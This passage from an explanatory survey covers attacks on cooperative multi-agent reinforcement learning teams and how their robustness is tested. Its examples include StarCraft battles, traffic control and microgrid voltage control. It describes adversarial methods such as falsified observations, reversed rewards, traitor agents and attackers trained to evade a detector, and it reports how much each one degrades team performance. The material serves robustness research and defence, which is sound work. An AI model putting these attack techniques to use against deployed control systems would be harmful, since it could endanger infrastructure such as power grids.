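Smaller subsets tolerate more false messages but give the agent less information. With nine messages, the clean subsets stay in the majority despite up to four false messages if the agent uses single messages, two if it uses pairs, and one if it uses triples. Pairs require 36 passes through the network, which take little compute compared with smoothing. In larger teams, the agent can vote over a random selection of subsets, but the guarantee then holds with high probability instead of certainty.

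In tests with nine agents collecting food and ten managing stock, voting over pairs kept the reward close to its normal level when one or two messages were false. With three false messages, the guarantee for continuous actions no longer applies, but voting still beat the alternatives. Ordinary agents sometimes did worse than agents that received no messages, and adversarial training did not help. The guarantee covers only messages, so the agent's own sensors need separate protection.

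### When no best policy exists

Smoothing and voting protect a team's existing policy. One could instead look for the policy that does best under the worst attack, but when the attack falsifies observations, there may be no policy that is best from every starting state. *What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?* (Han, Su and colleagues, 2022) shows this with a two-agent game.

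The game has two states. In state 1, the team earns a point if both agents choose the same action, and in state 2 if they choose different ones. The team moves to the other state when the agents choose the same action and otherwise stays where it is. Without an attack, the team can earn a point at every step, for a discounted return of 100 with $\gamma = 0.99$. The attacker can show each agent either state at any time. The table gives the team's return under the worst attack.

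| Policy | Starting in state 1 | Starting in state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Best policy without an attack | 0 | 0 |
| Always choose different actions | 0 | 100 |
| Always choose the same action | 50.25 | 49.75 |
| Choose at random | 50 | 50 |

To guarantee 100 from state 2, the agents must always choose different actions there. Since the attacker can make state 2 look like state 1, they must then choose different actions whichever state they observe, which earns them nothing if they start in state 1. Therefore, no policy is best for both starting states.

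The same conflict can rule out a robust Nash equilibrium, in which no agent or attacker gains by changing its policy alone. Each state has such an equilibrium by itself, but the equilibria for different states may require incompatible behaviour. *RoMFAC* (2022) notes that a Nash equilibrium may not exist in games of this type, and *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) notes that even a single agent may have no optimal robust policy. An equilibrium does exist under extra conditions. In 2023, He and colleagues proved this for attackers who never make two different states look the same, a result summarised in *Robustness to Multi-Modal Environment Uncertainty in MARL using Curriculum Learning* (2023).

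Han and colleagues propose a more modest goal, which is to maximise the worst-case return averaged over the starting states. They prove that some policy always achieves this if the numbers of states and actions are finite. If the game starts in state 2 with a probability of 70%, always choosing different actions earns 70 on average, while choosing at random earns 50.

These policies use only the latest observation. If the agents could also see and remember their true rewards, they could do much better in this game. They would start with different actions, and if the reward was zero, they would know they were in state 1. They would then choose the same action once, move to state 2 and choose different actions from then on. This guarantees 100 from state 2 and 99 from state 1, so one signal that the attacker cannot falsify removes almost all of the conflict.

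The existence proof does not guarantee that training will find the policy. Han and colleagues train the agents and their attackers together by gradient steps in opposite directions, which may not converge. In a navigation task with trained attackers, their teams averaged a reward of −400.8, compared with −537.6 for MADDPG. The attackers came from the new method's own training, so the test does not show how the trained team would perform against a new attacker.

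### Uncertain surroundings

The real environment may also differ from the one in training. A robust Markov game lets the transition probabilities vary within a set distance of their normal values, and each agent plans for the worst case. If a robot normally completes a turn with probability 0.95 and the permitted distance is 0.05, the team must allow for a probability as low as 0.90. The agents still see the true state, so the conflict in the example above does not arise. Han and colleagues cite proofs that equilibria exist when only the transitions or rewards are uncertain.

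Learning such an equilibrium can take a great deal of data. Gai and Shi (2026), in *Taming the Curses of Multiagency in Robust Markov Games*, compare the number of samples that different algorithms need. With $S$ states, $H$ steps per episode, $A_i$ actions for agent $i$ and a permitted error of $\varepsilon$, two of the results are of order

$$\frac{S H^3 \prod_i A_i}{\varepsilon^2} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{S H^6 \sum_i A_i}{\varepsilon^4},$$

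apart from a factor that both share. For ten agents with five actions each, the product is almost ten million and the sum is 50. An eleventh agent multiplies the first count by five and the second by only 1.1. The second algorithm pays for this with a steeper dependence on episode length and accuracy, and it defines the permitted uncertainty differently. For ten agents, ten steps and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, it needs about half as many samples as the first, ignoring constants, but for 20 steps it needs about four times as many.

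Gai and Shi show that the slower growth also holds in games with infinitely many states, provided that each agent's rewards and transitions are linear in known features. Their count is of order $H^9 d^3/\varepsilon^4$, where $H$ is the episode length and $d$ is the number of features. The number of agents does not appear in it, but doubling the episode length multiplies it by 512.

These algorithms search for a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which no agent gains by deciding in advance to ignore a shared plan. The number of samples needed to learn a Nash equilibrium can grow exponentially with the number of agents. For a team with a shared reward, even a Nash equilibrium may be a poor result, like the equilibrium with a reward of 7 in the climbing game.

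## How are teams tested, and what have the tests shown?

Existing guarantees cover only small perturbations, a minority of false messages or simple games, so most evidence of robustness comes from tests. A tester disturbs a trained team and measures how much of its return the team keeps. The result depends heavily on which disturbances the tester tries.

### What a test has to vary

A test needs several sources and sizes of disturbance. Teams trained with WALL won at least 85% of their battles under five conditions but 14% under a sixth. *Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares a new method, LEICA, with MAPPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm with a central critic. When random actions replaced 10% or 20% of the agents' own, LEICA teams did significantly better than MAPPO teams. At 40%, both did badly and the difference was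 no longer significant. *AgentComm-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for communication faults, recommends plotting performance against the severity of the fault and checking whether the ranking of methods changes as severity increases.

The timing of an attack and the choice of agents can matter more than the attack's size. In traffic tests, Standen and colleagues compared two rules for choosing which cars to attack and when. Both rules changed almost every targeted action, but one barely affected the reward and the other caused a series of crashes. The attacker's knowledge also matters, especially if the team has a defence. In a foraging task, Kazari and colleagues trained attackers against their own detector, and these attackers escaped it about 80% of the time.

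Test results vary by chance both between battles and between training runs. A team that wins 29 of 32 test battles could have a true win rate between about 76% and 97%. More battles with the same trained team narrow this range, but training again with a different random seed may produce a much weaker team. *Distributionally Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Robust Value Factorization* (2026) reports averages over five seeds, with 32 episodes per evaluation. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) trained 21 agents for each setup, attacked all of them and reported the one with median robustness.

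Full coverage requires many tests. Three sources of perturbation, three sizes, two timings, two ways of choosing agents, two levels of knowledge and five seeds already make 360.

### Why a weak attack gives false comfort

Zhou and Liu (2023), in *Robustness Testing for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested the same SMAC teams against five kinds of false readings. No reading changed by more than 0.1. The table shows how often a QMIX team of eight mixed units won.

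| Attack | One agent at a time | Two agents at a time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 90% |
| Random noise | 94% | 94% |
| Learned attacker that sets the readings directly | 84% | 81% |
| One gradient step | 65% | 13% |
| Learned attacker that first picks a bad action | 65% | 10% |
| Search for the worst agents and actions | 32% | 0% |

A tester who tried only the first two attacks would have judged this team robust. Zhou and Liu suggest that noise can even help a team, but each result comes from only about 32 battles, so the rise from 90% to 94% could easily be chance.

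The search in the last row keeps 400 candidate plans, each naming the agents to deceive and the actions to trick them into taking. It repeatedly combines plans and keeps those with the lowest predicted team value. The prediction comes from a separate network, trained on games in which the team sometimes acts at random, because QMIX's mixing network is unreliable when an agent misbehaves. The search chose its targets at every step, while the other attacks struck random agents, so its lead reflects the choice of agents as well as actions. The search was not always the strongest attack. When it targeted one agent in a team of eight marines, the team still won 84% of games, compared with 77% against the attacker that first picks a bad action.

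The direct learned attacker, which did so little harm here, was the strongest of six attacks when Zhang and colleagues introduced it for single agents. It learns by trial and error which false readings reduce the reward most, so it needs no gradients from the agent's network. A simulated four-legged robot earned a reward of 5,687 undisturbed and 5,261 under random noise, but −872 under the learned attacker, which made it walk backwards. Another robot, trained to react little to small changes, earned 4,292 undisturbed and more under three of the weaker attacks, but 2,511 under the learned attacker.

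Zhou and Liu think the method failed against teams because the attacker has to choose every reading of every agent, a much larger learning problem. They also trained the attacker to deceive all the agents but tested it on one or two. A learned attacker can be the best test in one setting and nearly useless in another, so the safest figure to report is the lowest return across several different attacks.

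### Gradient masking

Gradient attacks can fail even when a damaging perturbation exists, because the gradient is uninformative. Suppose a robot rounds its distance to an obstacle to the nearest 0.1 metres and brakes if the result is below 0.5. At a true distance of 0.43, the result is 0.4 and the robot brakes. A tiny change to the distance doesn't change the rounded value, so the gradient is zero and a gradient attack does nothing. But adding 0.03 gives 0.46, which rounds to 0.5, and the robot drives on. An attacker who tried a few shifts would find this.

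*Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) defines gradient masking as any defence that makes gradients useless to an attacker, for instance because they are too small, too noisy or point the wrong way. Masking can arise by accident. A very confident policy is one possible cause, because the usual measure of attack success has almost no gradient when an agent is nearly certain of its action.

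*Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) lists checks that can reveal the problem:

- Attacks with many steps should do better than attacks with one.
- Attackers who know the network should do better than those who don't.
- Gradient attacks should do better than attacks without gradients.
- An attack with no limit on its size should always succeed.

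The last check revealed masking in image classifiers that read paper ballots. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports that one network still classified 16% of images correctly under a many-step attack that could change every pixel to any value. Such an attack should have reduced accuracy to zero, so the remaining 16% was due to a failure of the attack.

These checks need adapting for teams, because an attack can change an agent's action without harming the team. A tester should therefore apply them first to the share of actions changed. For the team return, a natural comparison is with direct control of the same agent. As the budget grows, false readings should do nearly as much harm as direct control, provided that for each harmful action some reading makes the policy choose it. In their 2020 attack, Lin and colleagues came very close to the harm done by direct control. In Ahmed's grid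 tests, a one-step attack did far more damage than a ten-step attack with the same budget, which fails the first check. Masked gradients are one possible explanation.

*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) notes that exposing gradient masking usually requires designing a stronger attack for the particular network, which is slow, and proposes ways to measure masking directly. Search and learned attackers are the practical alternative for teams. Zhou and Liu's search only partly avoids the problem, because it picks agents and actions without gradients but then computes the false readings with a single gradient step.

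### Testing readings, rewards and actions

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2022) made an early attempt at broader testing with MARLSafe, presented in *Towards Comprehensive Testing on the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*. They argued that a team is secure only if it withstands attacks on its observations, rewards and actions, because an attacker can choose any of them.

The observation test shifts every agent's observations by up to 0.05 in one gradient step. The reward test reverses the sign of the highest 10% of rewards in each episode during training. The action test gives an attacker control of one agent. The attacker sees only that agent's observations and learns to make the team lose. The table gives win rates over 32 battles.

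| Test | QMIX, 5 mixed units | MAPPO, 5 mixed units | QMIX, 11 marines | MAPPO, 11 marines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Observations | 9% | 66% | 0% | 31% |
| Rewards | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Actions | 0% | 0% | 6% | 0% |

The teams' behaviour differed more than their win rates. With false readings, the units still fought but no longer worked together. After training on reversed rewards, they fled, because damaging and killing enemies, which normally earns the largest rewards, now brought penalties. One team of eleven marines lost only two members on average and killed no enemies before time ran out. In the action test, the traitor hid behind the others while they fought and lost, then walked forward and died.

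Guo and colleagues point out that a team of ten marines normally beats eleven enemies almost every time. A team of eleven marines that included a traitor nearly always lost to eleven enemies, so the loss of one marine's firepower does not explain the result. However, the team of ten had trained at that size, while the team of eleven had never learned to manage with a member missing.

One of the three tests changes every reading slightly, another corrupts the whole of training, and the third takes over one agent completely. Their budgets have no common scale, so the three rows cannot be read as a ranking of the dangers.

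### Robustness and resilience in 82,620 experiments

The large empirical study of 2025 by Li and colleagues tested many more conditions. Its robustness score is the return during a disturbance $u$, and its resilience score is the return after $u$ has stopped at step $k$ and left the team in state $s_u$. With $G_k = \sum_{t \geq k} \gamma^t r_t$ for the discounted reward from step $k$ onwards, a policy $\pi$ scores

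$$J_{\text{robust}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\big[G_0 \mid u \text{ active}\big], \qquad J_{\text{resilient}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\big[G_k \mid u \text{ over, state } s_u\big].$$

Both scores average over the disturbances tested. They are not fully separate in practice, because the resilience test starts from states that trained teams reached under disturbance. A team that resists the disturbance well may therefore also begin its recovery from a better position.

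The study covers 18 tasks: six with robot hands, six with swarms of small drones, three with traffic lights and three with voltage control. Li and colleagues call the environments "real-world" because they use the dynamics of real robots or data from real roads and power grids, but the experiments ran in simulators. The algorithms were MADDPG, MAPPO and HAPPO, a relative of MAPPO for agents with different roles.

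Each team faced six disturbances of its observations, six of its actions and one of its surroundings. To disturb the surroundings, the researchers varied properties such as mass and speed 50 times and kept the worst result. They scored robustness and resilience under each of the 13 disturbances and added one score without disturbance, making 27 settings. Testing these settings across five seeds, 18 tasks and 34 training setups required 82,620 experiments, which took about 230,000 hours on graphics processors.

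Teams that performed best under normal conditions also tended to be the most robust and resilient under mild disturbances. This relationship weakened as the disturbances grew stronger. An operator who expects only slight sensor noise can therefore concentrate on normal performance, but doing so prepares a team poorly for a serious attack.

Robustness to one kind of disturbance did not reliably predict robustness to another. Correlations in robustness were significantly lower between observation, action and environment disturbances than within each kind. They were also significantly lower between slight disturbances to all agents and larger disturbances to a single agent. MADDPG was more robust to altered actions, probably because it adds noise to its own actions throughout training, while MAPPO and HAPPO were more robust to false observations.

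Li and colleagues conclude that robustness does not generalise across kinds of disturbance, which is stronger than their test supports. The correlation across kinds was lower, but it was not zero. Most of the comparison also concerns ordinary teams with different training settings, not teams trained against one disturbance and then exposed to another. In the SMAC tests, every kind of adversarial training helped at least a little against every attack, although sometimes far too little.

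The training settings had a larger effect than the choice of algorithm in nine of the 18 tasks. The table lists the main results.

| Setting | What it does | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | Saves the version with the best combined score instead of the last one | Helped |
| Faster critic | The critic learns at a higher rate than the actor | Helped |
| Leaky ReLU | Network units still pass on a weak signal when their input is negative | Helped |
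| More exploration | Agents try more varied actions in training | Helped MAPPO and HAPPO; mixed for MADDPG |
| Parameter sharing | All agents use one network | Hurt overall; useful for agents with similar roles |
| GAE | Judges actions by blending rewards with the critic's predictions | Hurt |
| PopArt | Rescales the critic's targets | Hurt |

Several of these results contradict common practice and may not hold elsewhere. In further tests, GAE and PopArt did help on simulated walking robots, and parameter sharing helped in SMAC.

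With the best settings for each task, ordinary performance rose by 53% on average, robustness by 35% and resilience by 60%. The same settings raised the robustness of teams trained with ERNIE, the penalty on sensitivity, by 66% and their resilience by 83%. These gains are probably somewhat overstated because the researchers chose the settings for their high scores on the same three measures. Even so, researchers who compare a carefully tuned new defence with an untuned older one could mistake the benefit of tuning for that of the defence.

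### Failures without an attacker

A team can also fail when its sensors are accurate and its motors work, because its members have not learned to cooperate in some situations. An average score can hide this, since a team that scores 20 from 95% of starting positions and 0 from the rest averages 19, the same as a team that always scores 19.

Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026), in *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, look for such starting positions without disturbing anything. Their method, DisQ, uses the fact that agents with a shared reward should expect about the same return. For a starting state $s$, it adds up the differences between the agents' highest Q-values:

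$$D(s) = \sum_{i<j} \left| \max_{a} Q_i(o_i, a) - \max_{a} Q_j(o_j, a) \right|.$$

If three agents expect −40, −42 and −55, the differences between each pair sum to $D = 2 + 15 + 13 = 30$. The tester first measures $D$ in 25 ordinary episodes and sets a threshold that about 10% of starting states exceed, then runs only episodes whose starting state has a $D$ above that threshold. Checking a state takes one pass through each agent's network and no simulation.

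Gross and colleagues count an episode as a failure if its reward is among the lowest 5% in random testing. They add DisQ to random testing and to a genetic search, which breeds new starting positions from those with the lowest rewards. The table shows the results for separately trained agents in a game where one agent tells another which landmark to go to.

| Method | Episodes run | Failures found | Failure rate |
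|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 25,000 | 1,250 | 5.0% |
| Random with DisQ | 4,310 | 491 | 11.4% |
| Genetic search | 25,000 | 2,691 | 10.8% |
| Genetic search with DisQ | 4,444 | 1,008 | 22.7% |

This was one of the method's best results. In a landmark game with three agents that shared one network, random testing with DisQ found a failure rate of only 3.4%, compared with 5% without it. Results were also unreliable for poorly trained agents, because their Q-values were still bad predictions.

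Average reward can mislead, as tests in a coin-collecting game showed. For agents that shared a network, genetic search with DisQ selected episodes whose average reward was 29% higher than in random testing, yet the failure rate rose from 8.6% to 25%. The rate in random testing was above 5% because many episodes tied at the threshold. The selected episodes were more extreme in both directions. Genetic search without DisQ produced the same pattern, so DisQ was not the only cause.

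Agents can also agree and still fail, for example when two robots both expect an easy delivery and drive into the same narrow aisle from opposite ends. In a game where a knight and a wizard fight zombies, between 63% and 85% of failures had no large gap at any step, and DisQ did not help. Among separately trained agents in the two-agent landmark game, 22% of failures had a gap at the start and another 59% developed one later. Monitoring $D$ throughout the episode could therefore catch more of these failures, but it would require running the simulation, which checking only at the start avoids.

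One agent playing badly can also lower the reward, so a low reward does not prove that coordination was the problem. In the landmark game, collisions occurred in 48% of failed episodes and 22% of other episodes when agents had separate networks. When they shared a network, collisions occurred in 22% of failed episodes and 16% of others. DisQ also needs each Q-value to predict the team's return, so it would not apply directly to QMIX, where only the mixing network's output has to predict that return.

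### Tests on power grids

Power grids are a more realistic setting than StarCraft. In *Adversarial Robustness of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Secondary Control*, Shereen, Kazari and Dán (2023) simulated a microgrid, a small local power network, with four generators and no connection to the main grid. Fast local controls keep each generator stable but leave small errors in voltage and frequency, which a slower secondary control corrects. The study covers attacks on both voltage and frequency readings, but the learned agents controlled only the voltage, while a conventional controller handled the frequency. Each agent was rewarded for the voltage of its own generator, so the team was looser than one with a single shared reward.

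The study ran entirely in simulation, in episodes of 1.2 seconds. The assumed attacker knows the layout of the grid and the electrical properties of its lines and generators. It can read and falsify measurements at all four generators, unless stated otherwise, and can shift each voltage reading by up to 10% of the normal value and each frequency reading by up to 1%. The attacker builds a model of the grid, trains against a controller in that model and then attacks the real controller, which may be of a different type.

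The table gives the average of the largest voltage errors, as a percentage of the normal voltage. PPO and A2C are the two learned controllers.

| Attack trained against | Used on conventional | Used on conventional, local readings only | Used on PPO | Used on A2C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 16.6% | 13.3% | 6.6% | 8.9% |
| Conventional, local readings only | 16.9% | 13.3% | 6.4% | 8.7% |
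| PPO | 14.3% | 10.5% | 4.8% | 6.4% |
| A2C | 14.4% | 11.4% | 5.6% | 6.8% |

The learned controllers did better than the conventional ones in every row. Part of the difference may be because the ordinary conventional controller also uses measurements from neighbouring generators, so one false reading can mislead several controllers, while the learned agents use only their own measurements. But the conventional version without neighbours' readings still did worse than both learned controllers.

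The attack trained against PPO was the weakest attack on PPO. It caused an error of 4.8%, within the 5% band defined as acceptable in the agents' reward, while an attack trained against the conventional controller caused 6.6%. An attacker who knows the controller should do at least as well as one who does not, so training must have failed to find the strongest attack on PPO. Shereen and colleagues attribute this to the randomness of the learned controllers, which makes an effective attack harder to learn. The controllers may therefore be vulnerable to errors larger than 6.6%.

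For almost all the controllers, attacking two generators did nearly as much damage as attacking all four. One defence, designed to discard extreme readings from neighbours, did not get a fair test because this grid had too few communication links for it to work as designed. It became the version with only local readings.

*Vulnerability Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Distributed Secondary Voltage Control in Microgrids* (Taher and Sarwat, 2026) examines two attack scenarios on a larger test grid with six energy sources and a cooperative learned controller. *Impact Analysis of Adversarial Attacks* simulates false data, poisoned rewards and hidden triggers, but against a single learned controller. *Vulnerability Identification and Remediation of FDI Attacks in Islanded DC Microgrids* (2022) uses multi-agent reinforcement learning to find attacks on a grid, not as the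 controller under attack, and includes experimental tests.

None of these studies documents an attack on a deployed team trained with multi-agent reinforcement learning. The closest evidence from hardware is the gathering experiment with ten wheeled robots, which the researchers ran in an indoor arena with an adversary they had built. Shereen and colleagues cite the 2015 blackout in Ukraine as evidence that attackers can obtain critical information about a power grid and carry out a sophisticated attack, but not as an example of an attack on learned controllers. The lack of a documented case does not show that deployed teams are safe, since few may be in use and an operator might mistake an attack for an ordinary fault.
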